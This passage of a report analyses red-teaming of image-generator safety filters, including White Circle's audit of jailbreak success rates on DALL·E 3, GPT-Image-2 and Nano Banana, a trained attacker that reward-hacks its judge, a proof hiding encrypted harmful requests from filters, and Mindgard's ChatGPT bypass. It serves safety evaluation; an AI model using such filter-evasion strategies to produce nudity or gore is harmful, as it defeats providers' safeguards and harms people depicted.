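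The calibrated judge would flag about 104 images, 34 of them harmless, and would miss 30 violations. Its total would be close to correct only because the two kinds of error almost cancel.

The example assumes that precision stays the same when violations become rarer, and normally it doesn't. Let *b* be the share of images that are violations, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable images that the judge wrongly flags. Then

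precision = *b* × *r* / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

In the labelled set *b* was 28%, but in this example it is 10%. InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of 136 acceptable images, or 57%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 516 of the 900 acceptable images in the example.

| Judge | Violations found | Images flagged at constant precision | Images flagged at constant *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8 | 12 | 21 |
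| InternVL2 | 79 | 226 | 595 |
| Calibrated judge | 70 | 104 | 189 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a typical batch of images, because White Circle deliberately chose to label many images that had high Gemini scores, and acceptable images among these are the easiest to mistake for violations. Still, they show why even a calibrated judge can't establish a rate of 1% or 2%. At such rates most of the flagged images may be acceptable, so people have to check every flagged image. *RISE* does this for its main results on nudity. For categories with many flagged images, it instead multiplies the judge's rate by the precision measured on a labelled sample. On average, this corrects for wrongly flagged images but not for violations that the judge missed.

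Judges sometimes agree with people more closely than this. Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures. GPT-4o caught 86% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation service for developers caught 4% of the harmful ones. Jin and colleagues used a broader definition of harm that included implicit nudity, whereas White Circle counted only explicit violations and concentrated on borderline cases. GPT-4o may not do as well on pictures that have already passed a commercial output filter.

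### Three earlier results under the calibrated judge

White Circle ran three attacks with their original judges, or close substitutes, and then rescored the same images with the calibrated judge. The difference in success rates therefore comes from the judge, except in the last row, where the denominator also changed.

| Attack | Success with the original kind of judge | Success with the calibrated judge |
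|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming, on an open model | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style attack, on an open model | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT, on DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images from 990 calls (0.3%) |

The first attack trains a language model to write prompts and rewards it for variety as well as success. It passed its own judge every time, but the calibrated judge accepted none of its pictures. Training had taught the model to exploit its judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. A judge with a modest error rate on ordinary pictures can have a very high one on pictures from a search that selects for its mistakes.

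In the last row, the fall from 52% to 0.3% exaggerates the effect, because the first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of calls. The three images behind the second figure can come from at most three prompts, so the comparable fall is from 17 of 33 prompts (52%) to at most 3 of 33 (9%), which is still large.

False alarms could explain much of it. NudeNet wrongly flagged about 2 of the 136 acceptable DALL·E 3 images in the labelled set, or 1.5%. At that rate, a prompt that produces 30 images and no violations would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. If one flagged image counts as a success, about 12 of 33 harmless prompts would be recorded as successes. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two images, but it shows how a judge that seldom raises a false alarm can produce a high success rate when each prompt generates many images.

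The calibrated judge also misses roughly 30% of violations on DALL·E 3. Correcting for this would raise the count from 3 images to 4 or 5, still far below the 94 in 300 that the original RPG-RT paper reported. The comparison isn't direct, because the ten requests in the original test are not public and White Circle instead took 33 prompts from the published starting material. OpenAI may also have changed the service between the two tests.

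White Circle retrained all three attacks with rewards from the calibrated judge. The share of images that counted as violations rose from 0% to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven attack, from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI-style attack and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. The poor judge had evidently limited the attacks, but it was not the only problem. Only the first two reached more than negligible rates, on an open model with a permissive filter, and these gains disappeared under a stricter filter setting.

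### Attacks that found nothing on DALL·E 3

For three other attacks, the choice of judge made no difference. When White Circle repeated them on open models, SneakyPrompt succeeded 100% of the time, PGJ 96% and MACPrompt 92%, close to the published rates of 100%, 100% and 96%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% with both each attack's own judge and human reviewers.

These zeros give no information about false alarms, since there were none to remove. They show that success on an open model either never carried over to this service or no longer does. *RISE* reports that providers often block prompts that used to work, but its results can't distinguish such blocking from an original difference in difficulty, because nobody can now test DALL·E 3 as it was when the attacks appeared. PGJ and MACPrompt also rely on a commercial language model to rewrite requests. Current models now refuse to do this,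 so White Circle substituted its own model without such restrictions.

A count of zero is also compatible with a small true success rate. If each of the roughly 200 prompts in SneakyPrompt's set had been tried once, zero successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. White Circle's own search method did get human-confirmed violations from DALL·E 3, so the zeros don't mean that it blocks everything.

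SneakyPrompt appears in all of these studies, so its results show how far one attack's rate can vary:

| Study | Target | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, original conditions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images past the filter | 100% |
| Sheng and colleagues, common test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Harmful images according to a judge | 53.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two filters | Harmful images according to a judge and people | 6.75% |
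| *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* | DALL·E 3 | Images flagged by NudeNet | 4.67% |
| *RISE* | DALL·E 3 | Violations confirmed by people | 0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, common test | GPT-Image-2 | Harmful images according to a judge | 0.0% |

The 4.67% is 14 of 300 images. At the false-alarm rate above, NudeNet would wrongly flag 4 or 5 of 300 acceptable images, so false alarms alone probably don't explain the difference from zero. Stronger filters on DALL·E 3 or the choice of ten requests could explain the rest.

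### Weaknesses of the White Circle audit

Members of the team that wrote the paper labelled the images. They had an interest in the outcome, because the paper presents White Circle's own attack as better than the ones it re-checks. They also reviewed the results of that attack, which a lenient standard would have helped. A strict standard applied evenly would lower every method's rate, but the annotators could have been stricter with the other attacks than with White Circle's. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which method had produced each image.

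They also disagreed with each other fairly often. *RISE* measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the annotators agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. Agreement on nudity was 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the service, or about halfway between the two. Agreement on violence was 0.37 for DALL·E 3. The annotators had no detailed rubric or examples, which probably lowered agreement. If people can't agree on which pictures are explicit, some of a judge's apparent mistakes reflect disagreement among the annotators.

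Annotators can agree more often on text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a set of 400 chatbot answers on which three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, of 0.823. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because this alpha counts a disagreement between adjacent labels as smaller and the set includes plain refusals, which are easy to label. Before these image studies, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had already found that existing evaluation methods for chatbots significantly overstated the success of attacks compared with human judgement.

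Some features of the comparison favour the calibrated judge. White Circle used human labels to choose the judge's threshold, and apparently measured the judge on the same labels. The older judges kept the thresholds from their original papers, and some might have done better with equally careful tuning. White Circle also selected the nudity images by their Gemini scores and included extra high-scoring ones. This underrepresents violations that Gemini scores low, so Gemini's recall looks better than it would in a random sample.

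White Circle describes its reproductions as "best effort". FGPI had no usable code or data, so White Circle reconstructed the attack from its published description. A low success rate for a reconstruction is weak evidence about the original. The evidence is stronger for SneakyPrompt and RPG-RT, because White Circle used the published code and came within two percentage points of the published rates on an open model.

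Sheng and colleagues, at universities and research institutes in China, found the same broad result as White Circle. They repeated SneakyPrompt and PGJ successfully on open models but got a 0% success rate on a different commercial model, GPT-Image-2. No comparable check exists for the judge's precision and recall figures. White Circle plans to release its code and its criteria for nudity and violence, but not the unsafe images. Outsiders will therefore be able to run the judge on their own pictures, but not to relabel the ones behind the published figures.

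## Why such prompts exist and when they transfer

When White Circle repeated SneakyPrompt, the attack succeeded every time on an open model and never on DALL·E 3. Both results depend on a mismatch between the prompts a filter blocks and the prompts that lead a generator to produce prohibited pictures. The mismatch arises because the filter and generator are trained differently, and it varies from service to service.

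### The gap between filter and generator

Let *h*(*p*) be the probability, over the random starting noise, that the generator draws a prohibited picture from prompt *p*. Let *s*(*p*) be the prompt filter's score, and suppose the filter blocks every prompt with a score of τ or more. For a chosen level θ, such as 10%, the gap is the set

gap = { *p* : *s*(*p*) < τ and *h*(*p*) ≥ θ }

Every prompt in this set, stealthy or explicit, passes the filter and yields a prohibited picture in at least a tenth of its runs. The opposite error is over-refusal, where *s*(*p*) ≥ τ but *h*(*p*) < θ. Lowering τ shrinks the gap but increases over-refusal. Adding an output filter also shrinks the gap, because *h*(*p*) then counts only the prohibited pictures that the output filter misses.

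A filter learns from labelled prompts or works from a list of prohibited concepts, while a generator learns from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which learned to match captions with their pictures. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Disciplined Diffusion* that CLIP's training did not optimise its vectors to separate altered prompts from harmless ones. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows. A photograph captioned "feeding time at the kennel" contains dogs, so a generator trained on many such pairs will draw dogs for captions that don't mention them. A filter that learned only which words refer to dogs lacks that association.

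The function *h* is also specific to one generator. The same prompt can be harmful on one model and harmless on another, so a filter that checks only the wording can't classify it correctly for both.

Many prompts lead to the same kind of picture. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the kinds of picture that a person would tell apart. The encoder compresses this variety. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, a marker at the end of the prompt gathers information from all the other tokens, in effect summarizing the prompt. It did this more strongly than any other token for every prompt in a set of ordinary captions and a set of attack prompts. Two prompts with few words in common can therefore have similar summaries and produce similar pictures.

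An attacker needs the filter to misjudge only one of these wordings. If 10,000 wordings lead to the same prohibited picture and the filter blocks 99.9% of them, ten still get through. How long it takes to find one depends on which wordings the attacker tries. If each candidate has an independent probability *g* of getting past the filter and producing the picture, the search takes 1/*g* candidates on average.

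### Theoretical limits of filtering

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a good enough filter could close the gap completely for language models. It defines censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it is permissible and otherwise replaces it with a permissible one, such as a refusal. Language models can write computer programs, and a provider may want to prohibit programs that behave in certain ways. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. An exact filter for such a policy is therefore impossible.

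Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, which real systems don't have, so Glukhov and colleagues add a proof for texts of limited length. For any permitted text *a* and any forbidden text *b*, some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*. If the model applies that transformation on request and the user knows how to undo it, the user can recover *b* from *a*. A policy that forbids *b* in every form the recipient can decode must then forbid *a* too. Since *a* could be any permitted text, the policy has to forbid everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model carries out such transformations reliably, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models may not.

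Neither argument applies directly to pictures, because nobody runs a picture as a program and a scrambled picture doesn't show nudity to anyone who looks at it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state more generally, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, that if a model can produce every possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. They note that limits on output length can make exact enforcement possible, provided the policy is a fixed set of outputs and doesn't depend on what a recipient can decode.

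Pictures of a fixed size meet this condition. The number of possible 1,024 by 1,024 pixel pictures at 24 bits per pixel has about 7.6 million digits, but it is finite, so a complete list of the prohibited ones could in principle exist. In practice no one could write the list, and White Circle's annotators often disagreed about which pictures belonged on it. The obstacles for image generators are therefore the amount of checking required and the vagueness of the policy.

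#### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can work, because an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The proof covers filters that can query the model during training but have no access to its weights once in use.

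The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In one type, the solver has to square a number *r* *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The setter knows the two prime factors of *n*, so can take a shortcut. For example, if *n* = 77 = 7 × 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. If the primes are large enough, nobody else can find the factors, and *t* can be so large that a fast filter runs out of time while the model doesn't.

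Writing an ordinary-looking prompt involves many arbitrary choices between equally good words. In the proof, the attacker uses these choices to encode a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. This works only if innocent prompts vary enough that the attacker's looks like one of them, and if the model is built to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived. Two further theorems cover much stronger filters, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker through secret or public keys.

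They defend the contrived model by comparing it to cryptography, where flaws that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of over 60 million US dollars from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. For image generators, the comparison is still speculative. The laboratory attacks didn't need puzzles, because the filters misjudged prompts that a better filter might have caught. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often a filter fails on real prompts. Amer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own theorem, which gives no minimum for the average error.

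The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model fits some image services better than others. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a small text encoder, so a provider could easily put a language model in front of it that interprets prompts better than the generator does. In ChatGPT, the generator is part of a capable chat model, so a small filter would be weaker than the generator.

A provider can generate the picture and check it instead of predicting what the prompt will produce. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about output filters, which covers even filters that run longer than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They write that output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognise. Nudity and gore are much closer to this easy case, although automated judges have low precision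 on borderline pictures, which suggests that "trivial" is too optimistic.

### What transfer requires

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transfer for language models. A prompt optimised for one model transfers if it also elicits harmful behaviour from a different model, as judged by a criterion fixed in advance. In the paper's example, one prompt worked on models with 70 billion and 125 million parameters, so transfer is possible even across a 560-fold difference in size.

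For two image services A and B, the definition becomes

transfer rate from A to B = share of the successful prompts found on A that also lie in B's gap

The transfer rate from A to B can differ from the rate from B to A. Suppose B uses the same generator and filter as A but with a lower threshold, so it blocks more. B's gap then lies entirely inside A's. Every prompt that works on B also works on A, but possibly none of the prompts found on A work on B.

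A high success rate on B doesn't show transfer either, because a permissive service lets through many unoptimised prompts. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* reports success rates for SneakyPrompt of 4.67% on DALL·E 3, 11.67% on a service running the open model SDXL and 22.67% on Leonardo.ai. Part of this difference may come from how strict each service is with any request, and testing the unaltered requests would show how much.

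### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

An attacker can change either a model's input, such as the words of a prompt, or the vectors inside the model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, while attacks on internal vectors usually can't.

They first prove this for a simple case. One network turns the input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) and multiplies it by weights *w* to get the output *w* · φ(*x*). A second network rotates the vector and adjusts the weights to match, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both. But if someone finds a harmful vector δ to add inside the first network and adds the same δ inside the second, it points in a direction that means something else there. For a random rotation of vectors with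 *H* numbers, the average size of the effect on the second network, relative to the first, is about

√(2 / (π*H*))

For *H* = 768 this is about 3%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments.

They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Altered pictures that fooled some of the classifiers fooled the others nearly as often, whereas alterations to the internal vectors mostly failed on the others. Similarly, vectors placed in front of a language model's prompt and optimised on one model rarely worked on an independently developed one, but they did work across 13 versions of a single Llama model with different further training. The internal vectors of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction),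 compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), which used models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, makes a related claim in its title.

Users of a hosted generator can send it only inputs, so black-box prompt attacks are of the kind that can transfer between models. They may still fail on a particular model. Gupta and colleagues optimised text attacks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others that accept both text and pictures. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. None of these models generates pictures, so the argument applies to image generators only by analogy.

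### Encoders, training data, filters and meaning

Two generators that use the same text encoder receive the same vectors for the same prompt, so a wording that happens to fall close to a prohibited concept in one will do so in the other. Studies of altered pictures support this explanation indirectly. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes alterations that mislead many CLIP models, and *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) reports strong transfer between image-editing models of the same architecture and more variable results across architectures. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that text attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model, but little evidence that a shared image component mattered.

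Overlapping training data could have a similar effect even when models share no components, because models that learn from similar examples tend to learn similar associations. In an early study of classifiers, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the boundaries learned by different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, not only in those an attacker would choose. They also constructed cases in which attacks don't transfer. The training data of image generators may overlap least in explicit material, which matters most to an attacker, since OpenAI filters it out.

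Similar filters should fail on similar inputs. *GenBreak* (2025) reports strong transfer to commercial services and attributes it partly to training against filters like those the services use. If this explanation is right, a prompt should stop working when the filter changes, even if the generator stays the same.

The last possible explanation is that the prompt conveys a meaning that any capable model can identify. If so, prompts in ordinary language should transfer better than strings of odd words that exploit one encoder, and more capable generators should be more vulnerable. But a capable filter should also identify the meaning. Such prompts would therefore remain dangerous mainly where the filter is weaker than the generator, or where it identifies the meaning but wrongly classifies the requested picture as allowed under the policy.

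It is hard to attribute the transfer of published attacks to a single cause. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports success rates above 50% when prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are reused on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and attributes the modest drop in success to differences in comprehension. But all three generators include a CLIP encoder and the filters stayed the same, so the encoders, the filters or the prompts' common meaning across models could each explain the transfer. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes one of them at a time.

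### Changing only the filter's threshold

White Circle ran such an experiment for *RISE*, using one open generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. The service scores each picture for sexual content. The filter blocked pictures scoring above 0.85 at the lenient setting and above 0.05 at the strict setting. White Circle trained attackers at one threshold and tested them at both. The table gives the share of images that the calibrated judge counted as violations, without human confirmation.

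| Attack and the judge used in training | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI-style, original kind of judge | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI-style, calibrated judge | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven, calibrated judge | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

The text encoder, the training data and the generator's ability to interpret meaning were the same at both thresholds, so none of these is enough to make a prompt transfer to a stricter filter. Transfer was likely to fall, because every picture that passes the strict filter also passes the lenient one, but it didn't have to fall to zero. The attackers had apparently learned to produce pictures that scored below 0.85 but not below 0.05.

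For the FGPI-style attack, 8.3% is about 31 of 375 images from 75 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the absence of successes at the strict setting. But with no successes from 75 prompts, the true rate could still be up to about 4% of prompts.

When White Circle's own method searched directly at the strict setting, it still succeeded for an average of 4.75% of prompts over three runs, according to the same judge. This rate is per prompt, so it isn't directly comparable with the per-image rates in the table.

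Training at the strict threshold failed because the attackers had almost no successes to learn from. White Circle collected training examples for the FGPI-style attack from 312 starting scenarios. At the lenient setting, 1,444 calls produced 51 violations, or about one in 28. At the strict setting, 1,550 calls produced 3, or about one in 517. The few successes came mostly from the starting scenarios, not from anything the attacker had learned.

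### From open models to commercial services

Moving from an open model to a hosted service changes both the generator and the safeguards. DREAM, an attack method from 2025, learns a whole distribution of prompts. White Circle tested 2,048 prompts that DREAM's developers had released, rather than repeating the training. Half came from an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter, and half from one with an image filter. On DALL·E 3, about 16 of the prompts (0.8%) succeeded by automated scoring. The calibrated judge had a precision of 0.67 on a set with many more violations, so people might have confirmed ten or fewer of these successes. None of the prompts worked on GPT-Image-2.

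None of 2,048 published DREAM prompts succeeded on GPT-Image-2. If each prompt had one independent try, the true success rate is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This estimate applies to the published prompts, not to a new DREAM search against GPT-Image-2. Each prompt had originally faced one kind of filter and now had to pass several safeguards. OpenAI could also have blocked some of the prompts since their release.

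White Circle also tested whether a trained prompt writer keeps its advantage on another system. It trained the writer on results from the open generator at the strict threshold, chosen because it behaved much like a well-defended commercial service. Training raised the writer's success rate on that generator from 3.91% to 6.82% of prompts. On DALL·E 3, the untrained writer succeeded on 6.19% of prompts and the trained one on 5.35%. With 2,500 calls for each writer and three calls per prompt, that is about 52 successes against 45, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment doesn't show that training made the writer worse on DALL·E 3, and a small benefit remains possible. An open generator that is as strict as a commercial service may still let different prompts through.

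Transfer between commercial services can look much easier. *TYPO* (2026) reports success rates above 70%, by its own scoring, for prompts optimised on GPT-Image-2 and reused on other image models. Its requests come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests written for chatbots. They do not ask for nudity, and a service may screen other harms less strictly than sexual images. The DREAM result for GPT-Image-2 concerns different content and transfer in the opposite direction, from weak systems to a strong one. If most prompts that get past a strict service also get past a lenient one, prompts should transfer more readily from the strict service to the lenient one than the reverse. Without independent checks of the scoring, it's unclear how much of the difference between the two results this explains.

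### Strategies and exact wordings

An exact wording that succeeded on one system may have fallen just below a threshold there, and it may fall just above the threshold on another system. If a deterministic prompt filter blocks it on the new system, repeating it won't help. A strategy produces many different wordings, so some can work on the new system even if others fail. Even if only 2% of a strategy's prompts work there, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent prompts will.

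The same variety makes a strategy harder to block. A provider can blocklist a known wording, but blocking a strategy requires recognising what its prompts have in common. A strategy may also depend less on one filter's exact threshold, because White Circle scores it on many prompts and requests, which reduces the effect of a single lucky wording.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. On the open generator with the strict threshold, *RISE* compared a search over strategies with a search that evolved individual prompts, both with 2,500 calls. The strategy search succeeded for 3.67% of prompts and the prompt search for 0.9%. The prompt search also produced about half as many different word pairs per attempt. White Circle found a similar lack of variety in RPG-RT, whose successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined parts of prompts that people had written. When White Circle replaced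 this starting material with simpler prompts, RPG-RT had no successes under the calibrated judge.

These comparisons show that searching over strategies finds more successes on a single system. They don't measure how many strategies and how many exact wordings still work on another. White Circle reports that its strategies can work for new requests and can serve as a starting point for a search on a new service. It has withheld them to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't test this.

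Strategies also depend on the model that turns them into prompts. White Circle reports that they transfer only to a limited extent between prompt-writing models, and it saw a similar problem with the general instructions that guide the search. With the same generator, filter and number of calls, one prompt-writing model succeeded for 1.9% of prompts when given instructions tuned for a different model and 5.49% when given neutral instructions.

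## Outside tests of commercial services

White Circle also ran its strategy search against live services. The search first develops ways of wording requests for a particular service, then reuses the best ones on that service without changing them further. *RISE* reports that in the second stage, human reviewers confirmed that 13.33% of prompts produced nudity on DALL·E 3, 9.47% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% on GPT-Image-2. White Circle ran only the first stage on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, and human reviewers confirmed nudity for 40.1% of those prompts.

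### What the 13% counts

Each prompt had three tries and counted as a success if at least one of the pictures was explicit. The calibrated judge flagged candidates, and people then reviewed them. The numbers of prompts in the table are upper limits derived from the total number of calls.

| Service | Stage | Prompts | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | First | up to 833 | 11.84% | 5.16% |
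| DALL·E 3 | Second | up to 500 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | First | up to 833 | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Second | up to 500 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | First | up to 833 | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Second | up to 500 | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | First | up to 833 | 46.10% | 40.1% |

The 13% figure is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit picture in three tries on DALL·E 3, a model from 2023. Two press reports misstate it as a share of attempts. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes it to ChatGPT in its headline, and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* applies it to a group of models that includes GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. The share of attempts that succeeded on DALL·E 3 is between 4.4%, if every successful prompt produced one explicit picture,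 and 13.3%, if every one produced three. For GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, the range is 1.1% to 3.3%.

White Circle sent its prompts through APIs and used the stricter of OpenAI's two moderation settings for GPT-Image-2. In ChatGPT, a language model checks the request and may add details before the image model receives it, so the rate in the app could be lower or higher.

The human review mattered most on the strict services. Reviewers rejected about 45% of the flagged prompts on DALL·E 3 but only 13% on Leonardo.ai. They looked only at what the judge had flagged, so they couldn't catch explicit pictures it had missed. On labelled pictures, the judge missed about 30% of the explicit ones from DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and 9% of those from Nano Banana 2. The confirmed rates are therefore probably too low, especially for the two OpenAI models.

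The second-stage rates apply to an attacker who already has working strategies, and anyone else has to run the first stage too. Over both stages, White Circle got roughly one successful prompt per 36 calls on DALL·E 3, one per 42 on Nano Banana 2 and one per 138 on GPT-Image-2.

If each second stage had 500 independent prompts, the 95% intervals would be 10.6% to 16.6% for DALL·E 3, 7.2% to 12.4% for Nano Banana 2 and 2.0% to 5.2% for GPT-Image-2. On that assumption, GPT-Image-2 was clearly harder to attack than the other two, but the order of those two is uncertain. The real intervals must be wider, because prompts from one strategy tend to succeed or fail together. The search also varies from run to run. On the open generator with the strict filter, single runs gave rates between 3.67% and 5.57% by the judge's count, though some used four times as many calls as others.

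Infobae reports that Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, told Ars Technica that breaking a frontier model's defences doesn't take a frontier model. The prompt writer was a language model that anyone can download. Infobae adds that the method needs no cutting-edge infrastructure, but White Circle ran the prompt writer on four Nvidia H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. A model of that size can run on much less hardware, and people can rent such chips by the hour, so the hardware is a modest obstacle.

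### Violence and self-injury

White Circle also searched for graphic violence and self-injury, which overlap when a picture shows wounds. The judge flagged too many pictures for people to review them all, so all but one of the adjusted rates in the table are the judge's rates multiplied by its precision.

| Category | Service | Flagged by the judge | Judge's precision | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
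| Graphic violence | DALL·E 3 | 10.1% | 0.53 | 5.4% |
| Graphic violence | Nano Banana 2 | 54.9% | 0.38 | 20.9% |
| Graphic violence | GPT-Image-2 | 38.1% | 0.50 | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | DALL·E 3 | 1.8% | not used | 0.9% (confirmed by people) |
| Self-injury | Nano Banana 2 | 50.5% | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| Self-injury | GPT-Image-2 | 14.3% | 0.78 | 11.2% |

The adjusted rates depend on small samples. For violence on GPT-Image-2, the precision of 50% comes from about 40 flagged pictures, of which 20 were violations. The 95% interval for that precision runs from 35% to 65%, so the adjusted rate could be from 13% to 25% from this uncertainty alone.

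The method also uses the judge's precision on single pictures to adjust a share of prompts. Suppose the judge flags two pictures from the same prompt, and each flag has a 50% chance of being correct. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one picture is a real violation is 75%, but the adjustment uses 50%. The adjusted rates would then be too low, by an amount that depends on how many prompts had several flagged pictures.

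The annotators agreed about as poorly on self-injury as on violence, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 for DALL·E 3 pictures. White Circle also acknowledges that its criteria outside nudity are less strict, so a service may allow some of the pictures that White Circle counted as violent.

With these reservations, the ranking of the services varies by category. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity, while DALL·E 3 had the lowest for violence and self-injury. White Circle used a different language model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts in these two categories, because its usual one had found too few violations. The change probably raised the DALL·E 3 rates, so it doesn't explain why they are lower than the newer services' rates. The self-injury rate for Nano Banana 2 is the most reliable of the adjusted figures, since people agreed with 93% of the judge's flags in the sample. It may still be too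 low, because the judge missed 42% of the violations there.

### Retests of newer models in October 2026

White Circle also ran its attack on image models that OpenAI and Google released after the original tests. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, citing Startup Fortune, gives success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. A prompt again counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules.

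EURweb compares these rates with human-confirmed rates for the older models. The size of the increase depends on whether people also confirmed the new rates, which EURweb doesn't state. It mentions criteria calibrated against human reviewers, but that would also describe the judge working alone.

| Developer | Older model, judge only | Older model, confirmed | Newer model, status unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
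| Google | 15.80% | 9.47% | 20.7% |
| OpenAI | 5.06% | 3.27% | 7.8% |

If people confirmed the new figures, both rates more than doubled, and chance is an unlikely explanation with about 500 prompts per test. If the figures come from the judge alone, they should be compared with the judge's earlier figures, which reduces the increases to 31% for Google and 54% for OpenAI. Increases of that size are near the limit of what chance could produce. If people then rejected the same share of flagged prompts as before, the confirmed rates would be about 12% for Google and 5% for OpenAI.

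According to Watson, White Circle called both newer systems significantly easier to bypass than their predecessors. It suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that the developers may have prioritized capabilities over protection, but it tested neither explanation.

The developers, unlike outsiders, could test the first explanation by running the same prompts on the old and new models with the filters switched off. If better understanding is the cause, the new model should produce more prohibited pictures than the old one.

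Part of the increase may also come from a better-prepared attack on the newer models, if White Circle started its October searches from strategies it had found on the older ones.

OpenAI released two models with Images 2.5, Flare and Sunburst, and the 7.8% applies only to Flare. Flare is faster, while Sunburst puts more weight on precision and detail, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. Sunburst may behave differently under attack. OpenAI says Images 2.5 keeps the safeguards of Images 2.0 and adds to them, so a higher success rate is surprising. Neither OpenAI nor Google had answered Ars Technica's questions about the results when Watson published its account.

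### Mindgard's report on ChatGPT

Mindgard's researchers found their stealthy prompt for ChatGPT by slightly altering one that people were already sharing for its humorous results, rather than through an automated search of this kind. ChatGPT, then running the GPT-5.4 language model, responded with gory and sexualised pictures. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) relays these findings from a BBC report published in June.

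Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. The company took further action after the BBC contacted it, and said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. It also said it combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material. The researchers found that small changes to the wording still worked.

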